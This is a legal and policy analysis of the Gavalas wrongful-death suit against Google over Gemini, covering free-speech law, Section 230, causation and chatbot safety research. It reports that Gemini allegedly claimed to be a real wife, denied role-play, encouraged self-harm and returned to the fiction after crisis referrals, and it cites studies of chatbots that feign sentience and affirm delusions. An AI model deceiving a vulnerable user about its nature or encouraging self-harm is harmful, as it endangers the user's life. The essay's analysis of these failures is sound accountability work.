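Judge Anne Conway's May 2025 ruling in Megan Garcia's suit is the best-known decision on chatbots and free speech, and many people have described it wrongly. TechSpot's *Judge rules AI chatbot in teen suicide case is not protected* reported that free-speech protections "cannot apply to a chatbot". Courthouse News reported that Conway said Character AI's language models "are not speech". Garcia's own lawyers also overstated the ruling in Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), which announced that the outputs "are not protected speech".

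Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that Character.AI's output is speech "at this stage" (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*). She left the companies free to raise the argument again once they had gathered evidence, but the case settled before she returned to the question.

She also ruled partly in the companies' favour, finding that Character Technologies could assert its users' First Amendment rights and that users have a right to receive the chatbots' "speech", according to an Associated Press report republished by the Free Speech Center at MTSU. It seems odd to recognise a right to receive something that might not be speech. The two findings probably fit together best if the company could argue on its users' behalf but still had to show that the output was speech.

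Conway thought the companies hadn't shown this, because they gave no reason why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) should count as speech. They had compared chatbots to video games, which the Supreme Court protected in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), but she wanted them to explain the similarity, not just assert it. Eric Goldman, a law professor who often writes about internet cases, called her doubt "clearly, categorically, unambiguously wrong". He thinks that strings of words are speech by definition and that the real uncertainty is about who is speaking.

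Joel Gavalas can therefore cite *Garcia* to ask the court to postpone the question, but not as precedent for deciding it in his favor. A postponement would still help him by letting him see Google's records.

### Whether a model's words are speech

The Gavalas family's lawyers ask for a postponement, but they also say Gemini's outputs "are not speech at all" because no human produced them. A law clinic at the University of Colorado made a fuller version of this argument in *Garcia*, in a friend-of-the-court brief, which lets outsiders offer a judge their views. Writing for three youth organisations, the clinic argued that a language model applies statistical methods to its training data and has no human intent or expressive purpose, according to Grigic, in *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case*.

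Garcia made a similar point using *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), in which the Supreme Court asked whether a flag burner had intended to convey a particular message. Character Technologies replied that nobody had to prove intent because its characters' words were "pure speech", according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. The company is right about the test's usual purpose, which is to decide when conduct counts as expression. But judges have rarely had to ask whether anyone meant a written sentence, because until recently people wrote nearly all of them.

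The clinic also compared free-speech law with copyright law, which doesn't protect work that no human created. This argument is weaker, because the First Amendment protects people who publish facts even though nobody can copyright a fact.

The family's best support from the Supreme Court is a concurrence by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws that limited how social-media companies moderate posts. She thought the First Amendment would protect the use of an algorithm to carry out people's decisions about what to remove. But she asked whether that might change if a company handed "the reins" to an AI tool and let it determine which posts were hateful. Conway found the concurrence "instructive".

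Barrett's comment is a weak basis for a ruling. She wrote only for herself and said only that the answer "might" be different, as FIRE (2025), the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, pointed out in its brief in *Garcia*. She was also discussing software that handles other people's posts, not software that writes its own replies. But this difference may not help Google, because an AI tool that removes hateful posts applies a category a person chose, while Gemini allegedly wrote a conspiracy story nobody at Google had asked for.

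FIRE responds that developers never really give up control, because they choose the training material and then adjust the model until it responds as they want. The *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) from the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, explains the process in more detail. Workers label the data and grade draft answers by the company's criteria. The company also writes rules about what the model should and shouldn't say, and may give the finished chatbot standing instructions.

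Their historical example is ELIZA, an early chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote by hand. When a user mentioned "my mother", it asked about other family members, and when a user mentioned "my father", it asked about him. Weizenbaum couldn't predict every conversation, but the replies reflected his choices.

Gemini's replies are much further from anything a programmer wrote, and any replies that encouraged Jonathan to harm himself or others violated Google's stated policy.

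FIRE cites *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard* (2025) in support of protection, but the ruling also shows the difficulty of protecting a chatbot's answers. In that suit, over allegedly addictive video games, a federal judge in Illinois applied the First Amendment because the software had produced words and images "its human creators intended". He was thankful that computers do not yet, "on their own initiative, command us to act at their behest", which is very close to what the Gavalas family alleges Gemini did.

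The family's lawyers also have a problem, because they call Gemini's words "non-human" but blame Google's "deliberate design choices" and say that what happened "was not a malfunction". FIRE used a similar allegation against Garcia, quoting her complaint about "deliberate programming decisions" as an admission that people were behind the words. The best reply is probably that a deliberate choice doesn't have to express anything, as when an engineer adjusts a slot machine to keep people playing.

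The Center for Democracy & Technology and EFF say that users express themselves through a chatbot too, sometimes without realising it. They describe a journalist whose questions led Microsoft's chatbot to talk about secret, destructive desires. He was astonished, but they say he had in effect told it to pretend. Google could say Jonathan did the same with his AI "wife". But he allegedly asked Gemini whether they were role-playing, and it told him they weren't. It would be strange to treat that answer as his own expression when he was trying to find out what was true.

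Still, the family's claim that chatbot output isn't speech at all is probably too broad. FIRE asks whether the government could make AI systems leave the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black American pilots of the Second World War, out of history answers if no chatbot output were speech. A judge would want a good reason to take that risk, and the family doesn't need her to, because their lawyers could accept that Gemini's output is speech and argue that Google is liable anyway.

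### Whose right Google is defending

In *Garcia*, the companies relied on their users' right to receive output, not their own right to speak. Goldman saw an advantage in this, because the companies could avoid saying that they had published the chatbot's words, which might hurt them in a libel suit. But he thought they also gave up some of their strongest arguments. In *Gavalas*, Google appears to want both kinds of protection. It defends its own editorial judgments about when Gemini should refuse to respond, and also argues that the First Amendment protects more than speakers.

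Good authority supports a listener's right to receive speech. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask for foreign communist propaganda before the post office would deliver it. The Center for Democracy & Technology and EFF cite Justice Brennan's concurrence, in which he wrote that there was no need to decide whether a foreign government had a right to send the material, because Americans had a right to receive it. By that reasoning, users can have a right to receive Gemini's answers even though Gemini has no rights. Nobody in *Garcia* had claimed that a chatbot was a "person", although Conway noted that it isn't one.

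But someone who asked for a communist newspaper in 1965 knew what they would receive, whereas Jonathan allegedly believed that a conscious being was writing to him because Gemini had told him so. Listeners have a much weaker interest in receiving speech that deceives them about who is speaking. Even Goldman, who strongly criticised Conway's ruling, was "extremely uncomfortable" celebrating the right to receive content that a user had allegedly become addicted to and used for self-harm.

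Jonathan was an adult, which helps Google here. Sewell Setzer was 14, and governments have more room to protect children from harmful material. Adults can read about almost anything, and Google can argue that a court shouldn't limit Gemini to what is suitable for its most fragile users.

How much other users would lose depends on whether a jury blames Google for what Gemini said or for ignoring the flags on Jonathan's account.

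### Songs, broadcasts and magazines

If Gemini's output is speech, Google can draw on decades of cases in which families blamed a death or an assault on something someone had heard, watched or read. Courts have nearly always ruled for the publisher or performer.

*McCollum v. CBS* (1988) matters most here because it is a California decision about a suicide. Parents sued Ozzy Osbourne and his record company after their 19-year-old son killed himself while listening to Osbourne's music. They blamed songs including "Suicide Solution". The state appeals court upheld the dismissal. Under the Supreme Court's incitement test, speech loses protection if it is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so, and the court found that Osbourne's recordings didn't meet that test. It also found that he and the company had no duty to prevent the death, which they couldn't reasonably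 have foreseen.

In *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine* (1987), a 14-year-old died after apparently imitating a dangerous practice described in an article. A jury awarded damages, but a federal appeals court reversed the verdict because the article hadn't encouraged readers to try it. The magazine had repeatedly warned them not to. Google could compare those warnings to Gemini's crisis referrals, but the comparison is much weaker if, as the family alleges, the chatbot kept encouraging Jonathan afterwards.

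FIRE cites similar rulings about television violence and recorded music. In *Davidson v. Time Warner* (1997), a federal judge in Texas worried that a duty to police recordings would leave only "the most bland, least controversial music" on sale. Character Technologies relied on this line of cases in *Garcia*, and its lawyer wrote that "the medium makes no difference", according to Courthouse News.

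One exception is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which a federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers that a murderer had used. But the publisher had accepted, for the purposes of its legal argument, that it intended to help criminals, whereas Google denies any such intent for Gemini.

### A reply to one person

*McCollum* also gives the family a way to distinguish a chatbot from a song. The parents in that case relied on *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), in which a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey as he drove around the city. Two teenagers raced to find him, and one of them forced another driver off the road and killed him. California's supreme court upheld a verdict against the station and rejected its free-speech defence.

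The *McCollum* court said Osbourne's case was different because he had recorded the songs years earlier. He hadn't urged anyone to act in "real time" and had no "dynamic interaction with, or live importuning of, particular listeners".

By the family's account, Gemini replied to Jonathan within moments, using what he had just told it, and sent him to a real storage centre. According to the complaint quoted by CBS News, when he said he was afraid of dying, Gemini told him that he wasn't choosing to die. Osbourne couldn't know who was listening or how they felt, so he couldn't respond to a listener in this way. Google's argument that Gemini's outputs are "dynamic", in Mealey's wording, may help it deny that there is a fixed product to examine, but it also makes those outputs look less like Osbourne's recorded songs.

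*Weirum* is an imperfect precedent for the family because the station's staff planned the contest and knew what they were telling people to do, and the victim was an uninvolved driver. In *McCollum*, the lack of live interaction was one reason Osbourne won, but the case doesn't establish that live interaction is enough for liability.

Cases about people who encouraged a suicide in private messages are closer in some ways, although they were criminal prosecutions. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), Massachusetts's highest court upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had used texts and phone calls to press her boyfriend to kill himself, even after he became frightened. The judges held that the First Amendment didn't protect pressure that had overcome his will to live. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), however, Minnesota's supreme court held that the state could punish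 someone for assisting a suicide but not merely for advising or encouraging it. If a California court followed Minnesota's approach, it would matter a great deal whether Gemini only encouraged Jonathan or also helped him.

Intent is a problem for the family whichever case the judge relies on. The incitement test requires it, and nobody has suggested that a Google employee wanted Jonathan to die. The lawyers' argument that Gemini's words had no human author makes this harder, because it implies that nobody intended him to act on them. The family therefore needs a rule that makes a company liable for careless speech. *Weirum* provides one, and libel law offers a precedent too, since private individuals can often win by proving negligence.

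The Center for Democracy & Technology and EFF, which defend chatbot speech, wrote that recognising chatbot output as protected speech wouldn't settle how closely courts should examine restrictions on it, or mean that chatbots "may never give rise to liability".

### Section 230 and text from a company's own model

Section 230 prevents a court from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of someone else's content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) explains that the protection doesn't apply if the service is responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing that content. If someone posts a libel on YouTube, the victim generally has to sue that person, not Google, but Google's own chatbot generated the replies to Jonathan.

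In *Bogard*, a suit over dangerous videos on YouTube and TikTok, Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi found that Section 230 and the First Amendment largely barred the claims, according to Cooley's *Litigator of the Week* (2025), an announcement by the law firm that represented Google. Users, not the companies, had made those videos, so Google's success there is little guide to how Section 230 would apply to Gemini's answers.

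The most useful ruling on generated text comes from *Bouck v. Meta*, a suit about fraudulent investment adverts. The plaintiffs said scammers had given Meta's AI tool a basic message and the tool had produced new text and images to promote it. In March 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool wouldn't have produced the wording without "inspiration from the scammers", but said the wording was "still the creation of Meta", according to *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026).

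On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a similar suit, *Suddeth v. Meta*, because those plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread adverts the scammers had created. The contrast helps Joel Gavalas because, even if Jonathan supplied the ideas for Gemini's story, the scammers in *Bouck* had also supplied the idea for the adverts.

*Bouck* is only a trial judge's decision about facts alleged in a complaint. It came from the federal district that is hearing *Gavalas*, but it doesn't bind other judges there. In June, Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* anyway. He held that a federal securities statute barred the state-law claims because the plaintiffs had blamed Meta for false statements that led them to buy shares. Goldman says that in such suits, the argument that gets plaintiffs past Section 230 often defeats them on another issue.

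The Gavalas family faces no such securities rule, but they must be careful about how they describe Google's role. Their lawyers would answer a Section 230 defence by saying that Google created Gemini's words, and they answer the First Amendment defence by saying that the words aren't human speech. Both claims could be true, because Section 230 covers "information", which need not express anyone's thoughts. But the more firmly they describe Google as the author, the easier it is for Google to claim an author's First Amendment rights.

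The legal scholars Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content. The Daily Journal says just as definitely that it doesn't protect AI companies in wrongful-death cases. They may well be right, but no appeals court seems to have decided the question, and no judge is reported to have ruled on it in a case about a death linked to a chatbot's own words.

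Google may never ask for such a ruling in *Gavalas*, since the public summaries of its briefs don't mention Section 230. Google also didn't rely on Section 230 when it asked a Delaware court to dismiss a libel suit over its AI's output, though it would have been an obvious defence if the company thought it applied. That omission is only weak evidence that Google thinks it doesn't apply, because lawyers may leave out an argument for tactical reasons.

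### *Starbuck v. Google*

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, brought the libel suit. He says Google's AI tools falsely accused him of serious crimes. On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the suit. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the case as about Bard, Gemini's predecessor. But according to *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), the 22 statements Starbuck is suing over date from August to October 2025, well after Google had renamed Bard as Gemini. Jonathan was using Gemini for much of that time.

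Google argued that Starbuck's allegations were inadequate on three points: whether other people saw the statements, whether Google was sufficiently at fault, and whether he had suffered the kind of harm the law requires. For the purposes of the motion, Google assumed that AI output "can be defamatory", and Adams took no position on that assumption. She therefore didn't decide whether the output was Google's speech. Product liability wasn't part of the case.

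Her decision also says little about whether Google can get *Gavalas* dismissed, because Delaware's standard is easier for plaintiffs to meet. Starbuck had to show only that he could possibly win, while Joel Gavalas has to make a plausible claim in federal court. Adams even gave weight to the AI's own statements that it had given 2,843,917 users false information about Starbuck and that Google had deliberately biased it against him. She accepted that the tool might be able to examine its own programming and report on it accurately, but a federal judge could be much more sceptical.

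Adams's ruling on Google's warnings may help the family more. Google said it tells users that its AI can make mistakes, but Adams wouldn't dismiss the case on that basis because she couldn't yet tell what warnings people had seen. The judge in *Gavalas* may take the same approach to the crisis referrals.

Starbuck's evidence that Google knew about the problem is more direct than the Gavalas family's. He wrote to Google's legal department twice in the weeks before the first of the 22 statements. Nobody is reported to have warned Google about Jonathan, and his family relies on automatic flags. But as a public figure, Starbuck has to prove that the responsible people at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Joel Gavalas's negligence claim doesn't require that, though he still has to prove a duty of care and causation.

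The family may find it awkward to cite *Starbuck* while also arguing that Gemini's output isn't speech. A libel claim requires a false statement, and FIRE argued in *Garcia* that words can't defame anyone if they aren't speech. The family could more easily cite *Starbuck* for the narrower argument that Google can be liable for Gemini's output even if it is speech.

Starbuck could still lose after the court considers the evidence. OpenAI defeated a Georgia libel suit, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in May 2025, after evidence about ChatGPT's warnings and the circumstances of the chat persuaded the judge that a reasonable reader wouldn't have taken the false statement as fact. Google could use the full chat logs to make a similar argument about Jonathan, but it would have to address the evidence that he drove to a storage centre, armed, because he believed what Gemini had told him.

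## Whether Gemini caused the death and Google could have prevented it

Jonathan Gavalas died by suicide, and Google can argue that his own act was the legal cause of his death, whatever Gemini told him beforehand. His father will have to overcome that argument even if he wins on product liability and free speech.

### When a suicide breaks the chain of causation

California courts are more flexible than those that treat any deliberate suicide as breaking the chain of causation. An appeals court set out the state's rule in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). Someone whose negligence causes distress isn't liable for a suicide if the person who died understood the act and could have chosen not to do it. They can be liable if their negligence caused a mental illness that led to an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law that judges often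 consult, also allows liability when negligence causes insanity that "prevents him from realizing the nature of his act".

The family will have difficulty proving an uncontrollable impulse. *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself* (Jargon, 2026) describes transcripts, reviewed by the Wall Street Journal, in which Gemini reportedly set a countdown to Jonathan's death and suggested that he leave notes and videos for his family. A jury could take this much planning as a sign that he was in control of himself. In *Corales v. Bennett* (2009), the Ninth Circuit applied California's rule to a 14-year-old who killed himself after a vice principal threatened him with punishment. The court ruled for the school because it found no sign of an uncontrollable impulse.

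The family has a better argument about whether Jonathan understood what he was doing. Hours before he died, he asked what would happen to his physical body, and Gemini told him it would become an empty shell, according to Daily Citizen's *Man Takes His Life After Forming Romantic Relationship With AI, Lawsuit Alleges* (2026). So he seems to have known that his body would die but believed that he would go on living somewhere else. Google can point out that many people believe in an afterlife and still understand death, but few of them acquired that belief within weeks from a chatbot they thought was their wife. Both sides would probably call psychiatrists, who would have to work out Jonathan's state of mind largely from his messages.

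Jonathan's other troubles don't defeat the claim by themselves, because in California a defendant's wrong only has to be a substantial factor in a death, not the sole cause. TIME reported that he had missed several court dates in his domestic-violence case, and the arrest affidavit mentioned a "prior history of domestic violence". Along with the divorce and the unpaid mortgage, these troubles give Google another explanation for his despair, but they explain much less well why he thought dying would reunite him with Gemini.

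It is easier to hold defendants liable for a suicide if they meant to cause serious distress. *Tate* concerned alleged threats and deliberate humiliation, and the court said such defendants could be liable if their conduct was a substantial factor in the suicide. Nobody has suggested that anyone at Google intended to distress Jonathan.

Hospitals and others who take charge of a patient can also be liable for failing to prevent the patient's suicide. California's supreme court refused to extend that duty to church counsellors in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), after a 24-year-old man they had counselled killed himself. Google could argue that a chatbot has even less control over a person than a pastor does. But the main complaint in *Nally* was that the counsellors hadn't sent the man to a professional, whereas Joel Gavalas mainly alleges that Gemini created the danger.

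### What Google could have foreseen about an adult

A suicide is much less likely to break the chain of causation if it is the harm the defendant should have guarded against. Google wouldn't need to have foreseen the robot or the AI wife, only the general kind of harm. Florida precedent may also help the family. In *Chirillo v. Granicz* (2016), the state's supreme court let a jury decide whether a doctor should have foreseen the suicide of a patient who was living at home.

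Because Jonathan was an adult, it is harder to prove that the harm was foreseeable. Adults may talk about death, write violent fiction or describe a bad marriage without expecting a company to step in, and most of them are in no danger. The family therefore needs evidence that Google should have expected Gemini to harm some vulnerable adults, or that it had particular reason to worry about Jonathan.

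There is decent evidence of the general risk. Google says it built safeguards for people who express distress or raise the prospect of self-harm. In August 2025, while Jonathan was using Gemini, OpenAI acknowledged that its own safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew. That October, it estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week (cited in Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026, *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*). OpenAI published that estimate weeks after Jonathan died, so Google can't be blamed for not knowing it, but Google could have looked for similar signs among its own users.

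The evidence about Jonathan himself is more disputed. He worked in his father's business until late September, when he suddenly quit. His father, Joel, recalled him saying that Gemini had convinced him AI could be real, which Joel found odd but not alarming, according to Jargon. Google could argue that its software shouldn't be expected to notice what a close relative missed. But Google's systems had processed all of Jonathan's conversations with Gemini as they happened, and Joel hadn't read them before his son died. He found them on Jonathan's computer about two weeks later, and they filled 2,000 printed pages.

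OpenAI's handling of another case suggests that closer monitoring was possible. Its system for detecting "furtherance of violent activities" flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, and the company considered alerting the police, Fortune reported. OpenAI banned her, but she got around the ban with a second account and killed eight people in British Columbia the following February. The family could cite the case to show that a chatbot company can act on a worrying account, though Google could respond that shutting an account may achieve very little.

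### The referrals and the 38 flags

Google says Gemini referred Jonathan to a crisis hotline many times. The complaint says "no self-harm detection was triggered", but it also says Google's systems flagged his account 38 times.

The most detailed public count comes from the Wall Street Journal's analysis of the logs, as summarised by Daily Citizen, a news site run by the Christian group Focus on the Family. Jonathan exchanged nearly 5,000 messages with Gemini between 25 August and his death. Gemini challenged the fantasy at least 12 times and referred him to a crisis hotline seven times, although one of those referrals apparently arrived after he had died.

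If the count is right, Google's statement is accurate, provided six or seven counts as "many". The complaint would then be wrong that there were "no safeguards at all", and probably wrong that Google designed Gemini to "never break character". The family would have a stronger argument if they said that Gemini broke character but later returned to it. Jargon reports that Gemini reminded Jonathan several times that it was a language model engaged in fictional role play, and sometimes tried to end the conversation, but the story resumed.

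Jonathan did a lot to restart the story. When Gemini said it couldn't feel love as a human does, he objected, and the chatbot immediately agreed that it was his wife. In his last four hours he brought it back into character at least four times. Google can argue that a man who keeps restarting a story knows it is a story, or at least that no reminder would have stopped him. The family can answer that a person with a delusion is bound to protest when someone contradicts it, so a safeguard that gives way at the first protest will fail the people who most need it.

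The count may also leave out the earliest conversations, which are the most important. Daily Citizen says Gemini first interacted with Jonathan on 25 August, when it warned him that it was an AI without personal experiences. But according to the Miami Herald's chronology, he was already talking to Gemini aloud on 12 August. The Journal may have had logs only from 25 August onwards. If so, its analysis can't show who introduced the romance, or whether Jonathan first asked for a story.

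The statements about referrals and flags are compatible if the referrals and flags came from different parts of Google's system. A language model trained to write hotline referrals can do so without a separate detector. The 38 flags may have been labels from a classifier, a program that sorts messages into categories. The family's lawyers may be using "self-harm detection" to mean something that would have restricted the account or alerted a person.

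The flags may also have had little to do with suicide. IBTimes UK says they indicated self-harm, violence or illegal activity, and in September Jonathan was allegedly discussing weapons and an attack. A weak connection to suicide would help Google if the court separates that risk from the risk of violence, as Chief Judge Seeborg did in the Soelberg case.

Accounts conflict on the narrower question of what Gemini did in the hours after Jonathan's death. The family reportedly alleges that it stayed in the chat and gave no hotline referral, whereas Daily Citizen says Gemini's last message recommended calling a helpline. The timestamp on that message should resolve the conflict.

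### The records that would decide it

The printed chats are not enough to determine whether Gemini caused Jonathan's death or whether Google could have prevented it. A complete log would include the voice conversations, the details Gemini stored in its memory and any hidden instructions Google gave the model. It would show whether Jonathan set up the persona, and what he and Gemini did after each referral.

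The classifier's scores would show how Google's software rated the same messages. Such programs typically score each message and flag those above some threshold. If messages about "transference" scored low, the software missed a suicide plan because it was expressed in unusual language. High scores that led to no action would be much worse for Google, because they would suggest that the company had detected the danger and had no plan for dealing with it.

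Google's review rules should show whether someone was supposed to review an account after a tenth or twentieth flag, and access records should show whether anyone opened Jonathan's. If the rules required a review that never took place, the family would have a fairly ordinary negligence case.

None of these records can show directly that a stronger safeguard would have saved Jonathan. Engineers could run his messages through Gemini again with a shut-off added and see when it would have ended the session, but they couldn't know what he would have done next. He might have opened a new chat, much as Van Rootselaar opened a second account, or he might have slept or called his father. The family only has to show that he would probably have survived, and their best evidence may be his hesitation. He repeatedly told Gemini that he was afraid and worried about his family, so he may still have been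 open to persuasion.

### Whether chatbots can reinforce delusions

In cases about drugs and chemicals, lawyers distinguish general causation (whether something can cause a type of harm) from specific causation (whether it harmed this person). A court may well ask the Gavalas family to prove both. In an earlier case involving suicide, *Tobin v. SmithKline Beecham* (2001), a federal jury in Wyoming found the maker of the antidepressant Paxil 80% responsible after a man who had just started taking it killed three relatives and himself. The plaintiffs needed experts to testify that the drug could make some people violent or suicidal.

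Research on chatbots is much newer than research on antidepressants. The study closest to the Gavalas case, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore et al., 2026), analysed 391,562 messages from the real conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations.

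That fits Jonathan's story well, but the researchers chose people who already said they had been harmed. Their study can't show how often this happens, or whether long conversations lead to romance or romance leads to longer conversations.

*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung et al., 2025) used scripted user messages to test eight models on 16 scenarios in which a user's delusion, such as a romantic or grandiose one, grew over 12 messages. The models tended to go along with the delusions instead of challenging them. They offered help or a warning in only about a third of the places where it was appropriate, and in 51 of the 128 conversations they never did. They performed worse when the user only hinted at the danger.

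Broader research on flattery is consistent with this. Peart and colleagues cite a study by Cheng and colleagues in which 11 widely used models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did. They also describe a four-week randomised study of 981 people in which heavier daily use was associated with greater loneliness and less socialising. But participants chose how much to talk to the chatbot, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. The evidence on the role of voice, which matters a lot in this case, is weaker. Jargon cites German and Danish researchers who think that speech may blur the line between people and chatbots, but this is a theory rather than an experimental finding.

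This is fairly good evidence that chatbots often affirm delusions, but much weaker evidence that they cause delusions in people who were previously well. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) calls the science "still developing" and recommends laws requiring companies to disclose more. Stanford SPIRALS, a research project, recommends that chatbot companies share anonymous records of harm and of borderline cases with no reported harm. These records would help show whether Jonathan's experience was an isolated case or the extreme end of a common pattern.

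### Whether safeguards hold in long conversations

Peart and colleagues published the most careful recent test of this in November 2026. Working with three community mental health support workers in London, they wrote nine scenarios about depression, psychosis and domestic abuse. In each, a user asks for everyday help over 21 messages and mentions five worrying details, such as poor sleep or withdrawal from friends, either spread through the conversation or all in the last message. The researchers compared the model's final reply with what the support workers thought it should do, which ranged from gently suggesting help to setting the task aside.

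They ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models. The table gives the share of final replies that met the support workers' standard.

| Model | Details in one message | Details spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers hardly changed their expectations when the details were spread out, so the drop reflects a weakness in the models. Some of the low scores overstate the problem, because replies that mildly suggested seeking help often fell short of the standard. GPT-5.5 gave at least a mild suggestion to seek help in 71% of the spread-out conversations. An Anthropic model graded the replies, which might cast doubt on Claude's lead, but a researcher who separately scored 80 of them agreed closely with the model's grades.

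The study did not test any Gemini model. It also tested models without the memory, hidden instructions and extra filters that consumer products often have, and its 21-message conversations were very short compared with Jonathan's. It is most relevant to his early weeks, when a model might have had to connect a divorce, a growing attachment and talk of surveillance. By the end he was openly discussing his death. Gemini sometimes responded with a hotline, and its alleged failure was that it then went back to the story.

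Other experiments that Peart and colleagues review also found that how well safeguards work depends on how people reveal their distress. Kalinich and colleagues inserted suicidal statements into real therapy transcripts, and models flagged them less reliably the later they appeared in the conversation. In another study, DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts but only 51.9% of implicit ones.

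*Findings from an independent multi-turn capture-risk evaluation*, which its author posted on Google's developer forum, covers eight models, including the later Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, in fourteen short scenarios. Seven of the eight accepted a role as a person's only support in a crisis, so at least one of the Gemini models did. This is one person's self-published work and deserves much less weight than the Oxford study.

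*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok et al., 2025) turned 18 reported cases of serious harm linked to chatbots, including suicides and psychosis, into 2,160 simulated scenarios. Across 157,054 turns of conversation, the four models tested sometimes failed to detect distress or to keep it from getting worse.

A study with simulated users can show that a model gives dangerous replies, but not how those replies would affect a real person, who might fall in love, lose sleep or stop trusting his father. It certainly can't show whether Jonathan would have lived if Gemini had answered differently. Starting from cases that ended badly also leaves out people who had similar conversations and came to no harm. The family could use this research to show that Google should have tested for the danger, but they will need the logs and witnesses who knew Jonathan to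 prove what killed him.

### The test that Gemini 3 passed

In its response to the lawsuit, Google cited a self-harm evaluation in which only Gemini 3 passed every critical test. The main source for this evaluation is Angelo (2026), *Google's AI chatbot convinced a man they were in love*. Angelo doesn't name the evaluator or say how many scenarios there were, how they were scored or whether any lasted longer than one message. Without those details, the result is good publicity for Google but weak evidence that Gemini handles self-harm safely.

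Even an excellent test of Gemini 3 would be weak evidence about Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model Jonathan used, because scores can change greatly from one version to the next. Peart and colleagues note that OpenAI reported an increase from 27% to 93% in how often GPT-5 followed the company's rules for responding to delusion, psychosis and mania. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately in 56% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Opus 4.5 in 86%.

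The result could even hurt Google. Only Gemini 3 passed every critical test, so if the evaluator also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, that model must have failed at least one.

A passing score doesn't guarantee safety in ordinary use either. In the suit on behalf of the 13-year-old girl known as Emma, her lawyers at the EdTech Law Center say she began using Google's Gemini-powered AI Mode heavily in December 2025 and was exchanging thousands of messages a month by March. They allege that Google's executives knew the Gemini model released that December was the most dangerous yet. These claims are untested, but they concern the period after Gemini 3 came out.

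### What Google changed afterwards

Google announced its update to Gemini's hotline referrals in April 2026, about a month after Joel Gavalas sued. Quartz's headline, *Google is putting a crisis hotline inside its Gemini AI chatbot* (2026), makes the change sound substantial. Easier access to a counsellor might have helped Jonathan, but it wouldn't have stopped Gemini from returning to the story a few messages later.

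Guadalupe Hayes-Mota, who directs the bioethics programme at Santa Clara University, asked KQED who decides when the crisis prompt appears and how they decide. He wants proof that companies use clinically validated guidelines. The same questions apply to the 38 flags.

A limit on personas would address the family's complaint more directly. AI Tool Briefing's *Google Adds Crisis Tools to Gemini After Lawsuit* says Google introduced "persona restrictions" on 7 April along with the crisis tools. The site is a weak source, and its timeline of earlier cases wrongly links a Belgian man's suicide to Character.AI. Even if the report is right, the restrictions would matter to this case mainly if they covered adults.

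Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars the family from using these changes to prove a defect or negligence, but the court may admit them to show that a safer design was feasible if Google disputes that. The California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's version of the rule doesn't apply to strict liability claims. The families suing OpenAI in San Francisco may therefore be able to use its later fixes to prove a defect, which the Gavalas family can't do in federal court in San Jose.

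The federal rule also has limits. It covers the fix, but not necessarily an investigation that came before the fix. In a case about an air crash in Bali, the Ninth Circuit held in 1989 that the rule didn't keep out a report written after the accident. If Google studied Jonathan's chats before changing Gemini, the family could ask for the findings. The rule also doesn't protect anything Google did before 2 October 2025. If engineers had already built or tested a stronger safeguard by then and left it switched off, a jury could hear about that too.

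## What general-purpose assistants owe users compared with companion chatbots

Google offers Gemini as a general-purpose assistant, but Jonathan Gavalas allegedly treated it as his wife. Whether Google owed him the same duties that the maker of an AI girlfriend would owe depends on whether those duties should be based on how Google offers Gemini or how he used it.

One view is that a company's duties should depend on what its system can do and how people use it. Carmakers have to design for crashes, though cars aren't meant to crash, because they know some drivers will have them. Gemini can keep up a conversation for weeks, remember it and reply in a warm voice, and a lonely user gets the same thing from it however Google advertises it. If duties depended on advertising, a company could also avoid them by changing how it advertised the product.

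The other view is that a company's duties should depend on what it sells the system for. The maker of an AI girlfriend knows that nearly all its customers want an emotional attachment, and can design the whole product around that. Engineers can't design a general-purpose tool around its rarest use without making it worse for everyone else. Almost any modern chatbot can play a friend, so a rule based on capability would impose the same duties on a homework helper as on an AI girlfriend.

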